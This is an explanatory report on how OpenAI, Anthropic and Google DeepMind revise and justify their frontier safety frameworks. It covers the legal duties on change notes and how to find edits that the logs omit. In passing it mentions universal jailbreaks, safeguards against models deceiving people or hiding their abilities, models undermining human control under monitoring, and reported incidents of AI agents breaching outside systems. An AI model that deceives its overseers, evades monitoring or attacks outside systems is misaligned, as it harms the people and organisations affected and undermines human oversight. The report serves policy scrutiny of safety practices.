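# How AI developers record and justify changes to their threat models

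## Frontier safety frameworks, threat models and change logs

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which severe risks it assesses, what level of model ability prompts it to act, and what it then does. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Three of the best-known frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

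These documents deal with rare and very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no such figures; its term "catastrophic risk" covers things like existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. Other company policies cover smaller harms. Anthropic calls its framework voluntary, though laws now apply to some of what it covers.

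The companies revise their safety frameworks often. A new version can change which dangers a company tests for, whom it defends against and what it has promised to do. Most versions now come with a change log that lists what differs from the previous version. Anthropic's log covered nine versions by July 2026, less than three years after the first. Some of its entries contain a full explanation and others contain none. Readers need to know how the parts of a framework depend on one another to judge either kind of entry.

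### From threat model to safeguard

A frontier safety framework starts from a threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause a severe harm, by what path, and what an AI system would add. Threat models in the same domain, such as cyberattack or biological weapons, make up a risk category. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes what an AI model would have to be able to do before the threat becomes serious. Evaluations test whether a model can do it. If it can, the developer applies safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring for misuse, or guarding the model's weights. The weights are learned numbers, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls.

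Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be an identifiable causal path to the harm, and some evaluation must be able to measure the capability. The harm must also be severe in the sense above, "net new" (nobody could have caused it with older tools, such as those of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Domains that meet all five criteria become Tracked Categories, which in version 2 of the framework are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Domains that don't meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm become Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but does not measure at every covered deployment.

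Each of OpenAI's Tracked Categories has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model with that capability. A Critical capability creates a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

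### One biological threshold, step by step

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities covers the threat that terrorist attacks by non-state groups, using known agents, become more likely and more frequent. The attacker OpenAI has in mind is a "novice", which it defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the threshold when it gives such a person "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" refers to how much more the novice can do with the model than with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, a difference usually called uplift.

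The fixed year matters because a baseline of whatever tools people have today would include last year's chatbots, so each new model would seem to add only a little.

OpenAI relies on indirect tests because it would be irresponsible to have novices try to build a weapon. The tests measure whether the model supplies critical information at five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and whether it can work directly with relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. The automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI checks the automated results with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous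 behavior.

The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group considers the scores, the quality of the tests and anything else it knows about the model, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. Whether a model has reached a threshold is therefore a judgment. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which has access to a terminal and outside data sources, it treated the system as High in this category as a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

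If a model is designated High in this category, OpenAI must put security controls around it and must have safeguards against misuse in place before anyone outside the company gets access. To show that the misuse safeguards are good enough, OpenAI can argue that users cannot extract the dangerous help, that monitors would catch those who do before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access.

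Anthropic has a similar threshold for models that significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. It responds with protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which include classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, access controls for trusted users, and rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards. Anthropic's threshold includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's mentions only creating it, even though OpenAI's evaluations include the release stage.

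Small differences like this can have large effects. Suppose a developer replaced "novice" with "trained biologist" in its threat model and changed nothing else. Evaluators would have to measure how much the AI model helps someone who already knows the basics. Some models that crossed the old threshold would not cross the new one, and those that did would need safeguards that could stop a more skilled attacker. The edit would change what every later part of the framework requires, but a reader who compared only those parts would find no changes.

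### The versions up to December 2026

OpenAI first published its framework as a beta in December 2023. The other dates come from the documents and from the version lists that Anthropic (2026) and Google DeepMind keep on their websites.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Beta (December) | 1.0 (September 19) | – |
| 2024 | – | 2.0 (October 15) | 1.0 (May 17) |
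| 2025 | 2 (April 15) | 2.1 (March 31), 2.2 (May 14) | 2.0 (February 4), 3.0 (September 22) |
| 2026 | – | 3.0 (February 24), 3.1 (April 2), 3.2 (April 29), 3.3 (May 26), 3.4 (July 8) | 3.1 (April 17) |

OpenAI may replace version 2 of its safety framework. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it, some weeks after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same day, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still applied version 2's wording to a new model, and news coverage up to early December 2026 shows no version 3. As of July 2026, the latest versions were 3.4 for Anthropic and 3.1 for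 Google, but the companies' pages may now have newer ones.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation, which has no category in the Preparedness Framework. Readers could easily mistake the newer document for an update to the Preparedness Framework and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had added this risk.

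Version numbers are also a poor guide to the size of a change. Anthropic described both 2.1 and 2.2 as minor. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Version 2.2 amended only a footnote, but that footnote determined which insiders the company's security had to stop.

### Four kinds of change

Adding or dropping a risk category is the largest change a developer can make to its threat models. Dropping a category removes its threat model along with the routine tests and required safeguards that depend on it. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 and at the same time moved nuclear and radiological risks to its Research Categories. Readers will want to know whether a developer made such a change because the danger has shrunk, because the risk failed some criterion, or because another policy now covers it.

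A developer can also keep the category but redefine the attacker. This happens in misuse thresholds, where the attacker uses the model, and in security standards, where the attacker steals its weights. Anthropic's May 2025 footnote falls under security standards.

Rewording a threshold may move the line at which protections start. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 of its safety framework. The practical test is whether any real or plausible model would meet the threshold under one wording but not the other. If none would, the edit is a clarification.

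Finally, a developer can change a commitment without changing the threat model. It might test less often, share its findings with fewer people, or drop an exercise. In its 2025 change log, for example, OpenAI lowered the priority of safety drills in favor of continuous testing of its safeguards.

These kinds of edit overlap in practice. OpenAI's biological threshold includes the word "novice", so a change to the assumed attacker would look like a change to the threshold's wording. It makes more sense to sort an edit by how it changes the chain than by the paragraph where it appears.

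### Why the reason matters

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened one of the intervals that determine when it must run comprehensive evaluations, from three months to six. In the change log, it explains that the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. On its updates page, the company adds that its most recent evaluations had finished three days late and that the delay had improved them.

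A reader could see this change as Anthropic fixing a rule that had produced rushed work, or as the company relaxing a deadline it had just missed. The facts Anthropic disclosed fit both readings, and both may be right. The new six-month rule by itself would also fit a shortage of staff or a wish to keep up with a rival. Almost any edit to a framework can follow from new evidence, a clearer definition, cost or competition, and readers can't tell which from the new text alone.

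These reasons call for different checks. If a developer cites new evidence, it should be able to point to a result. If it says it only clarified a definition, no model's classification should change. If it cites cost, the questions are what protection it gave up and what it did with the savings. If it cites competition, its case depends on facts about other companies, and OpenAI has set conditions for this in advance. It may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also find that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

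To use these checks, a reader only needs to ask whether the stated reason would support the edit if it were true, and whether an outsider could check that it is true. The reader doesn't have to determine anyone's motives.

### Grading the evidence in a change note

The four-step scale below grades whether an outsider could find out about a change to a threat model. Each step includes a log entry where one exists.

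| Grade | What the note contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | The change alone | Anthropic 3.2: its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, may now approve the choice of external reviewers |
| Reason only | An argument, with nothing to support its factual premises | Anthropic 2.2: the few employees able to steal a model do "not significantly affect the risk level" |
| Evidence described | A finding or experience, with no source to consult | Anthropic 2.0: "We found that a three-month cadence forced teams" to favor frequency |
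| Evidence traceable | A finding, with a source that a reader can consult | None in OpenAI's 2025 log or the text of Anthropic's log through 3.4 |

Distinguishing a bare reason from described evidence takes some care. Anthropic gives a fairly detailed argument for version 2.2. It argues that the biological threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across the board, than from theft. Readers can examine that logic, but the entry doesn't give the number of employees in question or cite any test or incident that bears on how likely they are to steal anything, so it is rated "reason only". The entry on testing intervals is shorter but is rated one step higher because it reports something that happened.

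The grade also depends on whether the linked documents justify the change. OpenAI's log entry dropping persuasion links to its rules for model behavior and to a report on its investigations of misuse. Those documents show how the company plans to handle persuasion from then on, but they are not evidence that persuasion fails the criteria for a Tracked Category, so they don't raise the grade. Anthropic's entry for version 3.0 consists of two sentences and a link to a separate post with the reasoning, so a fair grade has to take the post into account.

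Developers often give their reasons outside the change log. OpenAI's fullest explanation of its 2025 category changes is in a box in the body of the framework, while its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes in general terms a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. For version 3.1, Anthropic's updates page is more informative than the log. Readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean two things, and the page states which one the company intended. It is best to grade the log first and then, separately, the best explanation the developer has published.

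The grade applies to the note about a change, not to the change itself. Version 3.2 gets the lowest grade, but it gives an oversight body more power over who reviews the company, and few readers would miss an explanation for that. Version 2.2 gets a higher grade, but it narrows the set of people Anthropic's security must stop, a change for which outsiders have more use for evidence.

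## What laws and company policies require a change note to say

Governments began writing rules for change notes in 2025, and companies have written others into their own frameworks. Most of these require a company to record that it made a change. Fewer require a reason, and none clearly requires evidence for that reason.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires a "large frontier developer" to explain changes. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines this as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all qualify.

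Such a company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its capability thresholds, its safeguards, and how it revisits and updates the framework. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The statute doesn't define "justification" or "material modification", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out the second omission within days of the signing. The 30 days run from the change, so a company can work under its new rules, and even release a model under them, before publishing its justification.

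The company must also comply with its own framework, so any process it describes there for making changes becomes legally binding. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A change note that misreports a test result could therefore break the law even if the company publishes it on time. The company may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

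The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported that the Attorney General sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' attacks on outside systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. But the caption cites the state's unfair competition law and a nuisance statute, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still come into the case. The suit is mainly about how OpenAI tested and monitored its models, and a ruling might not address change notes at all.

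### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, or by other means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security duties for models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones.

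The Code's rule on change notes is stricter than California's in that it applies to "any update", with no exception for small ones. Each update needs a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", a version number and a date.

However, this changelog goes to a regulator, and the public may never see the explanations in it. The company must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming it, but the Code's measures on updates do not require the company to publish the changelog. OpenAI, for example, describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of a separate Safety & Security Framework that it maintains for the Code.

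The Code also requires companies to reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or their adherence to it, has become materially weaker. One example is a serious incident or near miss involving a company's own models "or similar models", so an accident at one company can oblige another to reassess its framework. The assessment must cover any times the company did not follow its framework, and why. If the company then updates its framework, the regulator could ask for the assessment and compare it with the reasons given in the changelog.

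Enforcement began a year after the rules took effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could request information, demand access to models or order recalls. Google's version 3.1 and every Anthropic version up to 3.4 came out before that date.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose a similar duty. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended version closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

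New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to review their frameworks annually and, after "material" changes, republish them with a justification, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which described the act's amendment before it passed, gave the deadline as 30 days. The revenue threshold is $500 million, as in California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A justification that satisfies California will probably satisfy New York too.

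### The companies' own rules

Anthropic's rule is the most exact about procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record "the differences from the prior draft" in its log. The rule covers every difference, however small, but doesn't require reasons, so the log entry for version 3.2, which gives none, is consistent with it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments, and the reviewer could check the log against the policy text.

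The rule is weaker for threat models. Anthropic now sets out its threat models, and its criteria for choosing them, in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Each report must discuss noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous one and changes to the company's safety roadmap, but the policy has no matching requirement for changes to the threat models. Anthropic could describe a somewhat different attacker in its next Risk Report without editing the policy or adding to the log, as long as the report still covered the threats that the policy names.

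Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for a review at least once a year, and its trigger for earlier reviews is worded almost identically to the EU Code's. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies", which Google does not name, then review the assessment and any new version. In the section on updates, Google does not promise to publish a list of changes or the reasons for them, although it does publish a list. The list for version 3.1 has six entries, and only one gives a purpose: Google recommended stronger security for three kinds of misuse "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats". For the three earlier versions, the list gives only the version number and date.

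OpenAI has separate rules for changing its two framework documents. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, but this rule doesn't cover what outsiders learn about them. Under the more specific Frontier Governance Framework, several senior officials, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, may propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. Material updates go "for oversight" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which provides the company's models in the EU. Neither body has an explicit power to block an update. OpenAI also promises to publish a changelog with the changes and the justifications for material updates within 30 days. California can enforce that promise because OpenAI has named this document as its framework under SB 53.

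### Does a justification need evidence?

SB 53 arguably requires a change note to give evidence. In its findings, the legislature complained that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient" and called for "objective reporting". The act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. A company's unsupported assertion does little to make reporting consistent, sufficient or objective.

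The wording of the duty, though, better supports the view that a reason is enough. The same section of the act requires a company releasing a new model to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, so the drafters knew how to ask for findings. The rule on redactions also uses the word "justification", and there it can hardly mean more than a stated reason, because the evidence would often reveal the redacted information. Courts usually presume that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the rule that US federal agencies must give a reasoned explanation when they change policy.

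The EU Code has a similar gap. It requires companies to estimate when their models will reach higher risk tiers and to justify the estimates, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties", but it doesn't require that level of justification in a changelog. But the framework must justify its risk tiers, so a company that redefines a tier has to defend the new definition there as well as explain the edit in the changelog.

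On the four-step evidence scale, a note that gives no reason for a material change would fail California's rule, while a "reason only" note would probably pass. The ban on misleading statements may encourage companies to give only a reason, because citing a finding creates a risk of misreporting it.

### Who decides what is material?

The company first decides whether a change to its framework is material and so has to be explained. In California, the Attorney General can challenge that decision only in court. SB 53 requires a framework to describe any criteria that trigger updates, but those criteria govern when a company revises its framework and don't determine which revisions it has to explain. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the word "material" without defining it or specifying who applies it.

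For a capability threshold, a sensible test of whether an edit is material is again whether it would reclassify any plausible model. Companies' own labels are less reliable. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as "mostly clarificatory", then wrote in the next sentence that one of them involved "some substantive changes". If a company had to justify only material changes, it could cite the first description to avoid giving a justification, and a critic could cite the second to argue that it owed one.

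A company can also change what a framework requires without editing it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the High threshold for cybersecurity. The group argued that, at that threshold, the Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI rejected this reading but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the new model's safety report. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no action by the state on the claim.

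OpenAI published a narrower interpretation of a safeguard rule in a report about one model, while the framework stayed at version 2 with the same wording. This interpretation may well be what OpenAI originally meant. It is hard to call it a "modification" in the ordinary sense, so OpenAI may never have had a duty to justify it. A careful reader of the framework and its log would have missed the narrower interpretation. Anthropic's policy likewise lets the Responsible Scaling Officer make "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and its rule on the log covers only changes to the text.

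### Two documents and one duty

Anthropic's policy, like OpenAI's, is not meant to meet every legal requirement. Where SB 53 defines terms differently, Anthropic deals with the law in "separate compliance frameworks". Both companies have sensible reasons for keeping their policies separate from their compliance documents. Anthropic writes that it wants to keep its policy focused on its most central measures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, while SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's compliance document also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not.

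But the law may then require a developer to justify changes only to its compliance framework, while most outside readers follow the better-known policy. If so, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the changes in any of the five versions of its policy that it published in 2026, except changes that also appeared in a compliance framework.

A company arguably can't limit the duty in this way. SB 53 defines a framework by what it does, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it, and OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. The company could reply that the act requires "a" framework on ten listed topics, and that it has written one. The Midas Project based its complaint on the Preparedness Framework before the Frontier Governance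 Framework existed. Anyone making the same complaint today would have to answer this reply.

The narrower reading will probably hold in practice, because only the Attorney General can bring a case and a penalty of at most $1 million is a weak reason to litigate a definition. The ban on misleading statements fits the older documents better, because it covers a company's statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

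Google may be using one document for both purposes. Version 3.1 added a description of internal governance and more detail on risk management, which SB 53 and the EU Code both call for. If version 3.1 is Google's legal framework in California, its new Tracked Capability Levels look like a material modification, which Google had to justify publicly by May 17, 2026. The six-entry list alone would hardly meet that requirement.

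### One edit under every rule

Suppose a company changes "novice" to "trained biologist" in a biological threshold. It confirms the edit and puts it into effect on Monday, March 1, 2027, when New York's law will be in force. The edit is plainly material, because a model that helps only novices would no longer meet the threshold. The table shows what would follow under each rule if the company made the edit in a document that rule covers.

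| Rule | What the company owes | Reason required? | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | New text and a justification, in public | Yes | March 31 |
| EU Code | Changelog and updated framework, to the AI Office | Yes | March 8 |
| RAISE Act | New text and a justification, in public | Yes | March 31 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Presentation to two board-level bodies; public changelog | Yes | March 31 for the changelog |
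| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Review by the Safety Advisory Group | Not under the review rule | Before adoption |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Board approval; new text and a list of differences, in public | No | March 1 |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Review by governance bodies | No | No date given |

Anthropic's readers would see the new wording first, possibly with no explanation. In California, the company could probably meet its duty with one sentence that an outsider could not check, such as "Trained biologists are the more realistic threat." The EU's regulator would be better able to check the claim, because the company would also have to justify the new tier in the framework.

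The result depends heavily on which document the company edits. OpenAI's two documents currently describe this threshold in almost the same words, including "novice" and the comparison with the tools of 2021. If OpenAI changed only the Preparedness Framework, the compliance document would still refer to novices, and SB 53 would still require OpenAI to follow that document. But the compliance document does not tie any particular safeguard to that tier. It requires OpenAI to reduce the remaining risk to a level that OpenAI judges acceptable. The firm requirement to have safeguards ready before release is in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could weaken it there without clearly owing the public a reason under any of these laws.

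## Comparing two versions and finding changes the log omits

Companies decide what to put in their own change logs. OpenAI introduced its 2025 log as a list of "key changes", and Google summed up its 20-page April 2026 revision in six entries. Both companies also made changes that their logs leave out, several of which gave them more freedom. Readers have to compare the old and new texts to find these changes.

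### The procedure

1. Get the full text of both versions, from the company if it still offers them and from an archive if not. Save a dated copy of the announcement too, because companies edit web pages after publishing them.
2. Line up the texts by risk category and threshold instead of by page. For each threshold, set the old attacker, capability, tests and safeguards next to the new ones.
3. List every difference in substance, meaning any that could change what the company tests, whom it defends against or what it has to do. Go through the old version line by line as well as the new one, because nothing in the new text marks the place of a deleted sentence.
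4. Match each difference to a log entry. An entry counts as a match only if someone who had not seen the texts could learn from it what changed and in which direction.
5. Look for reasons in the announcement, the body of the framework, its footnotes and posts by the company's staff, and note where each reason appears.

A text-comparison program can speed up the third step, but it compares words, and companies often move text without changing it. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google explained in a footnote that it was listing only the safeguards needed for its own thresholds. In version 3.1, nearly the same sentence is in the body, so a program would report a deletion and an addition where little had changed.

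Moving a sentence can also widen what it covers. Google sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below its Critical Capability Levels to give itself time to prepare. In version 3.0, a note about automated AI research let Google base those alerts on information other than test scores. Version 3.1 has similar wording in its general rules, where it applies to every risk category.

Renaming terms can hide a deletion. Google's "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1" became a Tracked Capability Level called "Stealth and Situational Awareness", with almost the same definition. Nothing replaced Level 2, which described models that could undermine human control even under monitoring. In the log, Google mentions only that it merged the misalignment category into another one.

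A term can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) rated each model's risk before and after safeguards, and could release only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards. In version 2, "High" describes a model's abilities before any safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above "medium". Their wording is accurate, but a model that counts as High under version 2 could have been rated "medium" after safeguards under the beta. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the new rule a large retreat, then concluded that it was not a functional change, because both versions let OpenAI use safeguards to reduce the risk.

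Footnotes need as much attention as the body because they often set the scope of a rule. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, warns that its plain-text copy of OpenAI's beta may omit footnotes and tables. A reader can use that copy to show that the beta contained a promise, but needs the original to show that a promise was missing.

### What Google's log leaves out

When Google published version 3.0, its log had no entry for that version. The current log still doesn't describe version 3.0 or the two versions before it, but it links to all three texts, so a reader can compare them to see what changed.

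*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a blog post dated September 22, 2025, explained version 3.0. Google added a short section to the post when version 3.1 came out. The page now dates the update April 17, 2026, but it still has the September date at the top and the sentence "Today, we're publishing the third iteration". Anyone looking for an announcement from April 2026 could easily miss the added section.

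Google explains in the added section, but not in the log, that the Tracked Capability Levels would help it "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". It cited no test or incident, so the explanation's grade is "reason only". The section doesn't mention the stronger security level or the merged misalignment category.

A comparison of the two texts turns up at least eight further differences that the log does not describe.

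| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly duty | Update the framework | Review the framework | Looser |
| Retesting a new version of a model | If it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | Only if Google also believes the gain could undermine its case for accepting the risk | Looser on paper |
| Small private releases | No exemption from testing | Google may skip the full assessment under certain conditions | Looser |
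| Model passes an alert threshold but is still far from the critical level | Google may add tests | Google may move the alert threshold | Looser |
| Basis for alert thresholds | Test scores, with other information allowed for AI research | Test scores, expert assessments and other information in all categories | Unclear |
| Internal uses that need approval once a model can greatly speed up AI research | "Large scale" | "High-risk" | Looser for some uses, tighter for others |
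| Misuse by Google's own staff | Not mentioned | No safeguards required beyond baseline controls | Unclear |
| Conditions for accepting a risk | Given as examples | Given as a set list | Tighter |

A small edit to the retesting rule turned a reason for reassessment into a condition for it. In version 3.0, Google promised to reassess an updated model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better, explaining that such a gain might undermine the justification for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 requires a full reassessment only if Google believes the gain could do so. Google could therefore find that an updated model is much better and still decide not to repeat the full assessment. Version 3.0 did let Google skip steps where an earlier assessment was "still appropriate", so its practice may not have changed much.

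The exemption for small releases is in a footnote. Google may skip the full assessment for a release to a few trusted testers, for example, if it would accept the risk even from a model that had reached the threshold. That is reasonable, since it assumes the worst about the model. But someone who read only the body would think Google fully assesses every new frontier model before anyone outside the company can use it.

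The new rule on alerts is harder to judge. If Google set an alert too low, weak models would keep triggering it, and raising it would make sense. But Google would make that change in a response plan for a particular model, so outsiders comparing versions of the framework would not see it.

The change from "large scale" to "high-risk" extends the approval requirement to some internal deployments and may remove it from others. Google's new glossary defines high-risk internal deployments as uses that could enable severe threats, such as automating AI research or building internal security infrastructure. A small team using a model for such work would now need approval, while a company-wide rollout for drafting emails might not.

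Most of these differences are in the framework's risk management part, for which the log's entry is "Included more detail on our risk management process". The entry is true, but it fails the matching test because readers could not learn from it that Google had added an exemption or tightened its conditions for accepting a risk. The log omits changes that strengthen the framework as well as changes that weaken it, which suggests that Google was summarizing loosely rather than selectively hiding weaker promises.

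Google gave a reason for only one of the eight changes. It wrote in the body of the framework that, by its current assessment, background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by staff. The edit from "updated" to "reviewed" matches the yearly review that SB 53 requires, but Google did not cite the law as its reason.

### The fine-tuning tests OpenAI dropped

In its 2025 log, OpenAI also promises "more detail" where it narrowed a commitment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Goldman and Kahn reported that he objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

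Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. For instance, a tester could fine-tune a model on biological weapons problems to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Testing the model without fine-tuning might miss abilities that fine-tuning would bring out.

The two texts support Adler's main point. In the beta, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" as well as on base models. In version 2, it promises to test models with the best available scaffolds (software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks) and to adjust the tests to the access it expects attackers to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI therefore kept the fine-tuning commitment for models whose weights it releases, but not for models that stay on its servers.

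A search for "fine-tune" in version 2 brings up other passages that a reader could mistake for the beta's promise to imitate an attacker. A footnote exempts most models that OpenAI fine-tunes itself from additional safety measures if the original model stayed below the High threshold, but this rule concerns OpenAI's own products. Version 2 also lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can bring an existing model back under the framework, but this applies only when OpenAI lets users fine-tune the model.

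None of the log's twelve entries mentions the dropped commitment. The closest is the sixth, in which OpenAI says it gives more detail on how it draws out a model's capabilities and "will consider a range of techniques". Anyone reading that entry alone would expect testing to become more thorough. OpenAI's announcement also promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk, which gave readers little reason to look for a weaker rule on testing.

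OpenAI argues for its new rule by tying the tests to the attacker's access. People who can use a model only through ChatGPT can't retrain it, so a test without fine-tuning may represent them fairly well, but it would not represent an attacker who stole the weights. OpenAI did not present this argument as a reason for dropping the old promise, so the change counts as having no reason in the log and, at best, "reason only" in the body.

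The old promise may not have affected practice much. Before version 2 came out, Adler (2025), in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, praised OpenAI as the only company to have made this commitment but found limited evidence that it was following through. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, wrote more bluntly that OpenAI had ignored the part about fine-tuning. Adler accepted that dropping a promise is better than keeping it on paper and not following it, and was "overall happy" to see the framework updated, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off. Goldman and Kahn's article has no reply from OpenAI on this point.

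Other commitments in the beta are also missing from both version 2 and its log. In the beta, OpenAI committed to running new evaluations whenever effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms, more than doubled. It also promised that independent third parties would audit the evaluations. Under version 2, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if they are available and it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing. Stein-Perlman called this "weaker but more honest", because in his view OpenAI had ignored its promise of audits.

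The beta also required any team that wanted to change the framework to give the Safety Advisory Group its proposed wording and a summary of the evidence for and against the change. In version 2, the group still reviews proposed changes, but teams no longer have to summarize the evidence. The log's entry on governance omits this. The beta did not require OpenAI to publish the summaries, but if the company followed the rule in April 2025, it should have an internal document with the evidence for and against dropping the fine-tuning tests.

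### When the company changes its reading of the text

Comparing versions would not have revealed OpenAI's narrower reading of its safeguard rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model at the center of the Midas Project's complaint. The dispute depends on one row of a table in version 2.

The row covers the High threshold for cybersecurity, and its last column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires. One is protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment". That column contains no further condition. The phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears one column earlier, in a description of the risk that a model could get past OpenAI's own technical controls.

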